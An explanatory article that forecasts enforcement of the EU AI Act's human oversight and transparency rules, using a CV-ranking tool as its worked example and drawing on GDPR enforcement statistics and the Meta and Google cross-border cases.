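# Will the EU AI Act's human oversight rules be enforced? A forecast from GDPR experience

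## What do the AI Act's human oversight and transparency rules require?

Two EU regulations govern how organisations use software to make decisions about people. The older one, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), was adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. It covers nearly all handling of personal data by companies and public bodies, from mailing lists to credit scores. An organisation must have a legal ground for using the data, tell people what it does with them, and let people see and correct what it holds. Each member state has an independent regulator, the data protection authority, which investigates complaints and can impose fines. The most serious breaches can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When a company operates in several member states, the authority where it has its main EU establishment (the lead authority)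 runs the case and the others may object, a procedure known as the one-stop-shop. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all of them sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and draws more on product safety law than the GDPR does. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. The highest covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring, and the lowest covers the mass of software that the Act barely regulates. The Act sets the most demanding requirements for high-risk AI systems. These either do one of the jobs listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring, or serve as a safety component of a product already regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a surgical robot. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops the system and places it on the market,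 or on the deployer, the organisation that uses it in its work. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, are the main enforcers, while the AI Office, a part of the Commission, handles general-purpose models and some systems.

In July 2026, before the high-risk rules had taken effect, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems. No regulator has enforced these rules yet, so any forecast of enforcement has to rely on the record of other laws, most obviously the GDPR.

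### The provider of a CV-ranking tool

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications, scores each CV against the vacancy and ranks the candidates for a recruiter. A private employer with a few thousand staff buys it.

AI systems that screen job applicants are clearly high-risk under the Act. Point 4 of Annex III lists systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Commission also gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. Article 6(3) lets a provider claim that a listed system is harmless, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. But that exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, and scoring candidates very likely counts as profiling.

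The company is the provider, so it owes the duty of human oversight in Article 14. It must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, the provider has to enable the overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the recruiter looking at the ranking, they would be:

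- to understand what the tool can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice anomalies (say, that it marks down every CV with a career break);
- to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny;
- to interpret the output correctly, which includes knowing whether a score of 82 is a percentile, a probability or neither;
- to leave the tool aside for a given vacancy, or to disregard, override or reverse its ranking;
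- to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

All five are abilities that the provider must make possible. Article 14 does not oblige the recruiter to override anything, and on automation bias the provider need only enable the recruiter to be aware of it. If a recruiter knows about automation bias and still accepts every ranking, the provider has supplied everything this point requires. Whether a regulator could prove that oversight had failed in such a case is a hard question.

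The provider can meet the duty by building a measure into the product, such as hiding the score until the recruiter has opened the CV. It can also, or instead, identify a measure for the employer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter read a sample of the rejected applications. Article 14 contains one much stricter rule, which requires at least two competent people to confirm a result separately before anyone acts on it, but that rule applies only to remote biometric identification, not to hiring tools.

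Article 13 requires the provider to make the tool transparent enough for the employer to interpret its output and use it properly, and to supply instructions for use. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduce, the instructions cover the tool's intended purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, the oversight measures under Article 14, and how to collect and read its logs. Where appropriate, they also cover how well the tool performs for particular groups of people. For example, if the provider tested the tool mainly on graduates' CVs and found it unreliable for people changing careers, the employer should learn this from the instructions. Article 13 requires transparency only towards the deployer, in this case the employer, so applicants have no right to the instructions.

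### The employer and its recruiters

The employer is the deployer, and most of its duties are in Article 26. It must use the tool according to the instructions. Paragraph 2, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, also requires it to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Authority may be the most demanding requirement in that phrase. A junior recruiter may have completed all the available training and still lack the power to reject a ranking when a manager expects a shortlist by noon. But the employer keeps considerable discretion, because paragraph 3 preserves its freedom to organise its own staff and activities when it carries out the oversight measures. The Act does not set a number of overseers, a minimum time per decision or a required rate of checks.

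The Omnibus weakened the AI literacy duty in Article 4 but left the competence requirement for human overseers unchanged. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since July 2026, they need only take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and they do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. This weaker rule covers a recruiter who merely uses AI at work, but a recruiter who oversees a high-risk system will still have to be competent to do so.

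Several of the employer's other duties would matter in any later dispute. It must ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them. It must monitor the tool, and if it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months. Unless other law requires them to be kept longer, an applicant who first suspects discrimination eight months after a rejection may find that the best evidence has been deleted.

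The same article contains two duties to inform people. Before an employer uses a high-risk system at the workplace, it must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to the system, which would matter if the CV tool also ranks staff who apply for internal posts. Paragraph 11 covers outside applicants. It requires deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or help to make them, to inform those people that they are subject to the system. The paragraph does not require the employer to explain how the tool works or how much weight its score carries, so a single sentence on the application form would probably be enough.

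The employer in the example does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to *Article 27*, as reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that duty applies to bodies governed by public law, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems that check creditworthiness or price risk for life and health insurance (points 5(b) and 5(c) of Annex III). A city council that bought the same CV tool would have to describe, before first use, how and how often it would use the tool, which groups the tool would affect, what harm they might suffer, how human oversight would work and what would happen if things went wrong. It would then have to notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The Omnibus reduced the paperwork. The council may now cross-refer to the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing,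 and the AI Office is to supply a template questionnaire.

That GDPR assessment may be the only one a private employer has to do, but Article 26 requires the employer to use the provider's instructions when writing it.

### What a rejected applicant can find out

Article 50, which most people know as the Act's "AI transparency" rules, applies whatever a system's risk level but does little for this applicant. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, another reprint of the law, groups the duties by purpose: people must be told when they are dealing with AI, synthetic content must be marked, and whoever uses emotion recognition or publishes deep fakes must disclose it. A tool that only reads and ranks CVs triggers none of these duties.

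That changes if the provider adds features that interact with applicants or generate text. If a chatbot asks applicants screening questions, the provider must design it so that they are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If the tool drafts rejection letters, the provider must ensure that the text carries a machine-readable mark. The employer does not have to tell applicants that AI wrote the letter, because a deployer's duty to disclose AI-written text covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

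Article 86 also gives the applicant a right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right applies if the decision is based on the output of an Annex III system (critical infrastructure excepted), has legal or similarly significant effects, and is one the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A job rejection would normally meet those conditions, at least where the applicant believes that discrimination was involved.

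The Article 86 right to an explanation applies even if a recruiter was involved, as long as the employer decided "on the basis of" the system's output. This is wider than the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, which focus on decisions made without human involvement. But Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, expects this condition and the restriction to high-risk systems to limit the article's practical effect. The European consumer organisation BEUC is more hopeful. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively, which would take more than stock text.

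### Fines

Article 99 sets the maximum fines, and its main list of breaches does not mention Article 14. The list, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Article 16 by providers, Article 26 by deployers and Article 50 by either, and for breaches of some duties of importers, distributors and testing bodies. The Omnibus added two paragraphs of Article 25 to the list, on cooperation between companies in the supply chain.

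Providers can be fined for breaching Article 14 because Article 16(a) obliges them to ensure that their high-risk systems comply with Section 2 of Chapter III, which includes Articles 13 and 14. A provider whose CV tool gives the recruiter no way to override a ranking therefore breaches both Article 14 and Article 16(a), and is liable to the fine. This indirect route does not limit a regulator's legal powers, but anyone counting fines for Article 14 breaches may have to look under Article 16.

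Articles 27 and 86 have no such route. If a council skips its impact assessment or an employer refuses an explanation, the Act itself sets no maximum fine. Under the amended Article 99(1), member states must lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act. These may be fines, warnings or non-monetary measures, so penalties could differ a good deal between countries. Systems that the AI Office alone supervises are an exception, because the Omnibus allows the Office to fine a breach of any applicable provision up to the €15 million or 3% ceiling. The Office could therefore fine a general-purpose model developer that ranks its own job applicants with a tool built on its model, but not an ordinary employer that buys the tool.

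An employer with a turnover of €2 billion faces a maximum fine of €60 million, which is 3% of its turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, so a provider with a turnover of €40 million faces at most €1.2 million. The Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as companies above the small and medium-sized class with fewer than 750 staff and a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. For a company with a turnover of €150 million, the change lowers the maximum from €15 million to €4.5 million. Many specialist makers of hiring software could well be below these limits.

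Public bodies may face no fines, because Article 99(8) lets each member state decide to what extent its authorities can fine them. Councils, welfare offices and the police are among the main users of Annex III systems, so this choice could matter more than any percentage cap on fines.

### Dates, and why they moved

| Duty | Who owes it | Maximum fine set by the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
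| Articles 13 and 14: instructions, design for oversight | Provider | €15 million or 3%, through Article 16 | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 26: trained overseers, logs, notices | Deployer | €15 million or 3% | Same dates |
| Article 27: impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | None; national penalties | 2 December 2027 |
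| Article 50: disclosure and labelling | Provider or deployer, by paragraph | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2026; marking of content by older systems, 2 December 2026 |
| Article 86: explanation | Deployer | None; national penalties | 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect before December 2027 |

The Annex III rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It delayed the rules for Annex III systems by sixteen months and those for Annex I systems by twelve.

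The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Omnibus. First, the harmonised standards were late. These are European technical standards, and once they are cited in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows them is presumed to comply. Second, member states were late in setting up the authorities and testing arrangements that the Act relies on. The lawmakers reasoned that applying the rules anyway would have raised costs too much to justify keeping the original date. The new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being ready. Recital 40 calls on the Commission to have the supporting measures in place in time, "to avoid further delays".

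The Commission may also narrow the oversight duty for Annex I products before it takes effect. By 2 August 2027 it must adopt acts that specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and in those cases it may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, which include the human oversight requirement. The Omnibus removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk rules, and the Commission is to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

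Article 86 kept the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 because it is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus changed the dates of Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that duties generally keep their dates if the amendments did not address them. On paper, then, an applicant whom an employer rejected last month with the help of a CV tool already has a right to an explanation.

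The right to an explanation under Article 86 probably has no practical effect yet. It covers decisions based on a "high-risk AI system", and Article 6(2), the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the rules on general-purpose AI, prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy as enforceable since August 2026, but not the right to an explanation. On the other hand, lawmakers left Article 86's date unchanged when they postponed others, which may mean they intended the right to apply already. It seems safer to expect no significant claims under Article 86 before December 2027, and to treat the question as open until a court rules on it.

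### The grace period for systems already on sale

The December 2027 start date applies only to tools that are new or are significantly redesigned after that date. Under Article 111(2), operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules take effect come under the Act only if those systems later undergo "significant changes in their designs". The comparison of old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows that this exemption was already in the Act. The Omnibus postponed the exemption's cut-off along with the rules, giving providers sixteen more months to bring exempt Annex III systems to market.

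Recital 39 defines "already on the market" generously, applying the grace period to a type and model rather than to individual units. Once a provider has lawfully placed one unit on the market before the deadline, it may keep selling units of the same type and model afterwards without added obligations or new certification, as long as the design stays the same.

The provider of the CV tool sells its first licence in October 2027. In 2029 a second employer, new to the product, buys the same version. Under this rule, the provider does not owe that employer a design that people can oversee (Article 14) or instructions for use (Article 13). The employer seems to be free of its own duties too, because Article 111(2) uses the term "operators", which in the Act includes deployers. Read literally, this means the employer would not have to assign a trained overseer with authority, notify applicants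 or give explanations under Article 86. A rival whose near-identical tool first goes on sale in January 2028 must comply in full from the first day. The GDPR covers both tools throughout, so applicants ranked by the older one would still have some protection, but only what existed before the AI Act.

How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. Recital 39 is not quite consistent. One sentence says the grace period holds while the design "remains unchanged", and another says only a significant change ends it. The article itself uses the second, looser test, and a recital cannot override an article. The recital also reads as if its drafters had physical goods in mind, whereas hiring software changes constantly. Neither text makes clear whether retraining the scoring model on last year's applications alters the design or is ordinary maintenance. Providers have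 an obvious reason to call it maintenance, since the exemption would then continue. They also have a reason to hold back real improvements, including better oversight features, if those would make an older product subject to the whole Act.

The exemption for older systems is time-limited for public authorities. Under Article 111(2), providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for their use must "in any case" take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030. Cooley lists this as a special extended deadline for public-sector systems in general, moved from 2026 to 2030. That looks like a misreading, because the original Act had the same date and the sentence directly follows the exemption for older systems and limits it. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including public authority compliance deadline for legacy high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, also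 describes it as a deadline for legacy systems.

So a council that uses the October 2027 version of the CV tool has until August 2030 to comply, even if the provider never changes the design. A council that buys a tool first marketed in 2028 gets no extra time. The private employer using the October 2027 version has no deadline.

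## How often do GDPR breaches lead to a penalty?

Nobody knows how many breaches of the GDPR occur, so the nearest available measure is the share of regulators' cases that end in a fine. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb calculated this share for 2018 to 2023 in *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025), using statistics that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) collects from national authorities. The cases include both complaints and investigations that the authorities opened themselves. On average, about 1.3% of cases ended in a fine. Slovakia had the highest rate, 6.84%, and the Netherlands the lowest, 0.03%. The rate was 0.10% in France and 0.26% in Ireland, where most of the large US technology companies have their EU base.

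Official totals give a similar result. According to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), the authorities receive over 100,000 complaints a year. By late 2023 they had also opened over 20,000 investigations of their own and imposed over 6,680 fines. Five and a half years of complaints at that rate, plus the investigations, come to roughly 570,000 cases, with about 117 fines per 10,000 cases. This suggests that noyb's average is about right, although it is not an independent check because both calculations use the authorities' own figures. A little over 1% seems a fair base rate (the frequency in past cases from which a forecast starts).

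noyb is also a litigant. It files complaints, takes authorities to court and campaigns for more fines, so its interpretation needs more care than its arithmetic. For example, it credits its own litigation with almost 40% of all GDPR fines. That is a share of the money (€1.69 billion of €4.29 billion), not of the number of fines, and nearly all of it comes from two cases against Meta. noyb also contrasts the 378 fines that the Spanish authority issued in 2022 with 3.7 million Spanish speeding tickets. But a camera can prove speeding in a fraction of a second, and few data protection cases are that simple.

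### What the fine rate leaves out

Complaints without merit can explain part of the low fine rate. The GDPR obliges authorities to handle every complaint, and several authorities told EU researchers that most are trivial or unfounded. If half of all cases were groundless, the fine rate among the rest would be 260 per 10,000. Even if nine in ten were groundless, the rate would be 1,300 per 10,000, meaning that about seven in eight well-founded cases would have ended without a fine.

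Many of those cases ended in some other way. The Commission counted over 20,000 amicable settlements, three times the number of fines. Austria, Hungary, Luxembourg and Ireland used them most. In a typical settlement, the complainant gets a satisfactory answer and the company pays nothing. Authorities can also issue warnings, reprimands and orders. In 2025, the Belgian authority reprimanded Google for refusing to remove two links from its search results, and the Austrian authority ordered the deletion of unnecessary cookies from Microsoft software used in schools.

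In some countries these measures far outnumber fines. German authorities, for example, used their corrective powers in more than 11,000 decisions between 2019 and late 2023 (EDPB, 2023). They had imposed 2,106 fines since 2018, so fewer than one in five of these decisions could have included a fine.

A broader measure of formal action is the number of corrective decisions, including fines, per 10,000 complaints received. In 2022 this was about 1,010 in Germany, 512 in Spain, 146 in France, 72 in Italy and 13 in the Netherlands. The measure is rough, since a 2022 decision may concern an earlier complaint or no complaint at all. Still, Germany looks different on this measure, with about one decision for every ten complaints. The Dutch figure remains very low, which means the Dutch authority rarely used any of its formal powers.

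Differences in counting also affect the country rates. Some authorities do not collect all the statistics the Commission asked for. One authority investigates anonymous reports but does not count them as complaints. The figures for 2023 stop in the autumn. Small differences, such as Finland's 21 per 10,000 against Sweden's 25, therefore mean little. But counting methods are unlikely to explain why the Slovak rate is more than 200 times the Dutch one.

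### A few decisions make up most of the money

The countries that fine most often tend to impose small fines. The table below covers the eleven countries for which noyb published rates. It also shows 2025 fines from the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* and the staff and budget figures that the authorities gave the EDPB in 2023.

| Country | Fines per 10,000 cases, 2018–2023 | Fines in 2025 | Total in 2025 | Staff in 2023 | Budget change, 2020–2024 |
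|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 684 | 542 | €0.47 million | under 100 | +6% |
| Bulgaria | 419 | 81 | €0.78 million | 77 | +100% |
| Cyprus | 312 | 13 | €0.09 million | under 100 | +130% |
| Greece | 265 | 24 | €1.58 million | under 100 | −15% |
| Croatia | 254 | 13 | €6.73 million | under 100 | +33% |
| Ireland | 26 | 4 | €530.77 million | 220 | +64% |
| Sweden | 25 | 3 | €0.02 million | 134 | +58% |
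| Finland | 21 | 3 | €3.77 million | under 100 | +31% |
| Poland | 18 | 32 | €15.34 million | 264 | +84% |
| France | 10 | 84 | €486.85 million | 288 | +39% |
| Netherlands | 3 | 4 | €1.21 million | 208 | +62% |

Slovakia's 542 fines averaged €865, while Ireland's four averaged €133 million. Ireland's average is so high because of one €530 million fine on TikTok. Its other three fines, all on public bodies, totalled €773,000. Ten of the thirty countries that report to the EDPB each imposed less than €100,000 in fines over the whole year.

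Fines in 2025 totalled €1.15 billion, according to the EDPB (2026), though its country table adds up to €1.16 billion. Ireland and France accounted for 88% of the total value but only 4% of the 2,161 fines. Ireland's TikTok fine alone made up 46% of the total, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. If Ireland had issued that fine in 2026 instead of April 2025, the 2025 total would have been little more than half as large. Annual totals are therefore a poor guide to whether enforcement is rising or falling.

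Total fines to date are just as concentrated. The *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026), by another law firm, CMS, lists 2,685 published fines worth €6.11 billion up to March 2026. Ireland imposed nine of the ten largest. The ten largest fines on the Irish regulator's list add up to €4.01 billion, about two thirds of the CMS total for all of Europe.

CMS warns that its tracker misses many fines because authorities do not publish all of them. The tracker's latest edition added 440 fines, while the authorities reported 2,161 for 2025 alone. The missing fines are probably small, so the tracker's total in euros should be more reliable than its count.

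The size of fines differed between countries from early on. *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (2020) tested how well basic facts about each case predicted the fine, and found that the country imposing it helped explain the amount. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of published research, covers early decisions with fines ranging from €90 to €50 million.

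### How much has been paid

Ireland had collected about 0.5% of the value of its fines by April 2026. *Fines*, the public list kept by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, shows €4.04 billion imposed and about €20 million collected. Of the 35 listed fines, 21 have been paid, but nearly all of those were small, and more than half fell on public bodies such as councils and universities. One €17 million fine on Meta accounts for 85% of the total collected. The only other large technology company to have paid is Twitter, which owed €450,000. Business Recorder (2026) similarly put the amount collected from such companies at €17.5 million.

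The gap exists because, under Irish law, a fine becomes payable only after a court has confirmed it. If the company does not appeal, the regulator applies to the Circuit Court for confirmation and then gives the company 28 days to pay. The regulator cannot collect anything while an appeal is pending, and the ten largest entries were all under appeal in April 2026. In 2023, the regulator imposed €1.55 billion in fines and collected €815,000, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026).

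The unpaid sum has grown since. In September 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million over its use of location data, after an inquiry that began in February 2020. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that this brought the Irish total to about €4.5 billion, of which barely €20 million had been paid. By mid-November, Google and the operator of the dating app Tinder, which was fined €11 million in October, had both challenged their fines in court, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026) and *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026).

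Unpaid fines may still be collected. In June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld the regulator's findings against TikTok and left the €530 million fine standing, according to The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*. If TikTok pays, the share of Irish fines collected will rise from 0.5% to about 12%, so one or two judgments could change the Irish record substantially.

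They could also change it in the companies' favour, as happened in Luxembourg. The regulator, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over its targeted advertising, and the country's Administrative Court annulled the fine in March 2026. PPC Land (2026) reported that the court confirmed most of the breaches it examined but found that the regulator had skipped two analyses that EU case law now requires before a fine. The case went back to the regulator nearly five years after the original decision.

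The CNPD (2026) argues that its main action succeeded anyway, because Amazon brought its data processing into line with the order that accompanied the fine. The CNPD is judging its own work, but the case shows that a company can comply with an order and still successfully refuse to pay the fine.

The Irish collection rate should not be applied to Europe as a whole, because it reflects a national rule that courts must confirm fines and an unusual concentration of very large fines on companies that can afford long appeals. Smaller organisations in Ireland have mostly paid their fines.

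### Do fines change behaviour?

*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (published in 2025 but written before the GDPR was adopted) argues that, to be deterred, a firm must see a considerable chance of being caught and having to pay. A fine that is too low can have the opposite effect, because the firm learns that it can afford to break the law. It also notes that many firms break the law out of ignorance, and that information may help them more than punishment.

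On that theory, GDPR enforcement should be a weak deterrent. About 1% of cases end in a fine, and many breaches presumably never become a case. The largest companies are much more likely than average to be fined, but in Ireland they can delay payment for years.

There is little direct evidence. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a fine on their own company would push its decision makers towards compliance, and 61.5% said the same of fines on other organisations. The second figure is surprisingly high and, if accurate, would mean that a few well-publicised fines can influence many firms. But these are opinions about what managers would do, given by people who work in compliance and may welcome anything that makes managers take their advice.

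The Commission's report also credits fines with making companies "take data protection seriously". That phrase comes from a study based on interviews with the data protection authorities, who were assessing their own influence. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* reports that academic work on fines has focused on comparing amounts between countries and predicting them. A convincing test would measure what firms do with personal data before and after a fine, ideally including competitors that were not fined. Without such a test, it seems reasonable to assume that fines have some deterrent effect, but not to estimate its size.

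### Resources, law or choice?

The authorities mostly blame a lack of resources. In 2023 only five of them considered their staff numbers adequate, and 57% said they were not properly equipped to take part in the GDPR's cooperation procedures. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* summarises interviews with case officers at the UK regulator that support this explanation. Limited resources affected the regulator's priorities and made it prefer cooperation to confrontation. Because the authorities must also answer every complaint, they have less time for their own investigations, which can uncover breaches that no complainant would notice.

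Differences in resources do not explain the differences in fine rates between countries well. The authorities in the five countries with the highest fine rates in the table all had fewer than 100 staff in 2023, while four of the six with the lowest rates had more than 200. Greece had one of the highest fine rates although its authority's budget was shrinking, and Slovakia had the highest with almost no budget growth. The Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years, but according to noyb, fines did not increase significantly.

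Spain and the Netherlands make a good comparison because their authorities had similar workloads in 2022, with about 69 complaints per member of staff in Spain and 76 in the Netherlands. Spain took 774 corrective decisions and the Netherlands 17, a 45-fold difference that is hard to attribute to staffing. Part of the difference may come from the kind of case, since Spain often fines private individuals over security cameras, which is presumably quicker than investigating a bank.

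noyb also compares the Dutch authority's 2023 budget of almost €37 million with the €1.98 million it imposed in fines that year. This is a weaker argument. Regulators are not supposed to make a profit, and the ratio depends heavily on the year. The €290 million fine that the same authority later imposed over transfers of drivers' data to the United States is worth nearly eight years of that budget.

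Legal limits affect GDPR fines in a few countries. Slovenia's authority could not impose them until the country passed the necessary law in 2023, and it issued 80 fines in 2025. Czech law does not allow the authority to fine public bodies, an exemption that the AI Act will also permit. In Denmark, only the courts can impose fines. One Danish court fined the furniture company ILVA about €13,300 for keeping data too long. After the EU's Court of Justice clarified which turnover counts, a higher court raised the fine to about €200,700, the level the authority had proposed.

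Appeals are a more general legal obstacle. In Romania the recipients challenged all 26 decisions that found an infringement, and in Belgium 39% of challenges succeeded. National courts often overturn decisions on procedural grounds, as in the Amazon case, so an authority has to spend more time preparing a fine if it wants the courts to uphold it. This extra work is a burden, especially for a small regulator facing a large company.

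The low rates in France and the Netherlands result from the authorities' choices, not from staffing or law, since both authorities have the power to fine and have used it on a large scale. The Commission stresses that authorities have discretion over how to divide their resources between their tasks. France appears to use that discretion to impose heavy fines in a small number of cases, while Slovakia issues hundreds of fines so small that a company of any size would barely notice them.

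The most likely explanation is that limited staff and the duty to handle every complaint keep fine rates low everywhere, while enforcement policy accounts for much of the difference between countries. The evidence is a comparison of national averages, which cannot fully separate an authority's preferences from its national procedures or the complaints it receives. noyb goes further and blames a lack of political will to confront technology companies. Authorities with similar means behave very differently, but the figures do not show why. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority's budget will therefore not be enough to predict how often it fines.

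## Why were cross-border GDPR cases slow and disputed?

When an authority leads a cross-border case, its enforcement choices affect people outside its own country. The one-stop-shop spares the company some thirty parallel investigations and is supposed to give people across Europe the same outcome. But the largest cases took years, and the authorities often disagreed about what the outcome should be.

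### From complaint to court

A diagram in the EDPB's *Clarity in action* (2026), its annual report for 2025, shows the main steps. With the time limits that the GDPR itself sets, they are:

1. A person complains to an authority, usually the one at home, or an authority opens a case on its own initiative.
2. The authorities work out which of them leads. A company's main establishment is normally its central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides why and how it uses the data. If nobody in the EU takes those decisions, the company has no lead authority, and each national authority can act alone on its own territory.
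3. The lead authority investigates and shares relevant information with the other authorities concerned.
4. It sends them a draft decision. They have four weeks to raise "relevant and reasoned" objections.
5. If the lead authority accepts the objections, it circulates a revised draft. If it rejects them, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB (the Board) under Article 65 of the GDPR. The Board has one month, or two in complex cases, to reach a binding decision by a two-thirds majority. After that a simple majority is enough.
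6. The lead authority adopts the final decision within a month. It cannot depart from what the Board decided.
7. The company can challenge the final decision in the lead authority's national courts.

The GDPR limits the later steps to weeks or months but originally set no deadline for the investigation. Under Article 66, an authority that sees an urgent need to act can take measures on its own territory for up to three months and ask the Board to order final ones.

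### Meta's "contract" with its users

Shortly before the GDPR began to apply, Meta changed the terms of service that people had to accept to use Facebook and Instagram. According to Zhou (2025), in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, the legal argument was that users entered into a contract with Meta by accepting the terms, and that Meta had to process their data, including for targeted advertising, to perform it. The GDPR does allow processing that is "necessary for the performance of a contract", such as when an online shop uses a customer's address to deliver a parcel.

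If Meta had relied on consent as its legal ground, users could have refused targeted advertising and kept their accounts. Because it relied on a contract instead, they could refuse only by leaving the service.

Law Street Media reported that an Austrian and a Belgian user complained about Meta on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. A third complaint, about WhatsApp, came from Germany. According to Silicon Republic, noyb brought all three on the users' behalf. The complaints went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) because Meta's EU headquarters is in Dublin.

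The DPC circulated its draft decisions on Facebook and Instagram in October 2021, almost three and a half years later. It found that Meta had not told users clearly enough what it did with their data, and it proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million in the Facebook case. But it accepted the contract as a legal ground. It reasoned that everyone knows Facebook and Instagram are personalised services funded by personalised advertising, so the advertising is part of the bargain users accept.

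Ten of the 47 authorities consulted (Germany alone has more than a dozen) objected to other parts of the drafts, mainly the legal ground. They argued that people join a social network to communicate with each other and that it can offer this without tracking them for advertisers. According to Zhou, critics among the authorities warned that the Irish approach "reduces the GDPR to a pro forma instrument".

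The central disagreement was over who decides what a contract is about. If the company decides, by writing its business model into the terms, it can make almost any processing "necessary" and the legal test loses its purpose. If regulators decide, they must judge which parts of a service are essential, which the DPC thought went beyond their role. The objectors probably had the better argument. In a German competition case in July 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose, and it doubted that personalised content met that test.

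In December 2022 the Board overruled the DPC on the legal ground and told it to raise the fines. The DPC adopted its final decisions on 31 December, according to its *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*. It announced them on 4 January 2023, with fines of €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram, as RTÉ's *Facebook and Instagram fined €390m by Irish data watchdog* reported. The DPC also ordered Meta to bring its processing into line with the law.

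In April 2023, Meta changed its legal ground to "legitimate interests" rather than consent. The GDPR allows this ground when a company's interests outweigh those of the people affected. In July, Norway's authority used the emergency procedure to ban the practice in Norway for three months. The Board then told the DPC to impose final measures across Europe. In November 2023, five and a half years after the complaints, Meta finally began asking European users either to consent to targeted advertising or to pay for a version without it.

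Litigation over the case continues. Meta has appealed against the fines in Ireland. It has also gone to the EU's General Court to challenge the EDPB's two decisions on the contract ground and its 2023 emergency decision. The EDPB listed all three actions as pending in its report. Meta also challenged the EDPB's 2024 opinion on "consent or pay" models. The General Court dismissed that challenge in April 2025, and Meta appealed.

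### The complaint that stayed in France

noyb filed a fourth complaint on the same day in May 2018. It concerned Google's Android phones and went to the French authority, the CNIL. The legal issue was similar, since noyb argued that Google forced people to agree to its use of their data when they set up a phone. A French group, La Quadrature du Net, added a complaint on behalf of about 10,000 people a few days later.

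On 21 January 2019, just under eight months after the first complaint, the CNIL fined Google €50 million for unclear information and invalid consent. It decided alone because there was no lead authority. Google's European headquarters was in Dublin, but the CNIL found that this office did not yet have the power to decide how Google used the data in question. France's highest administrative court upheld the decision in June 2020, including the CNIL's authority to make it. The case took about 25 months including the appeal, much less time than the DPC needed to produce a draft decision on Facebook.

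Google transferred responsibility for its European users' data to its Irish company on 22 January 2019, the day after the fine, a change it had already announced. From then on, the DPC led cross-border cases involving Google, including the long inquiry into its use of location data.

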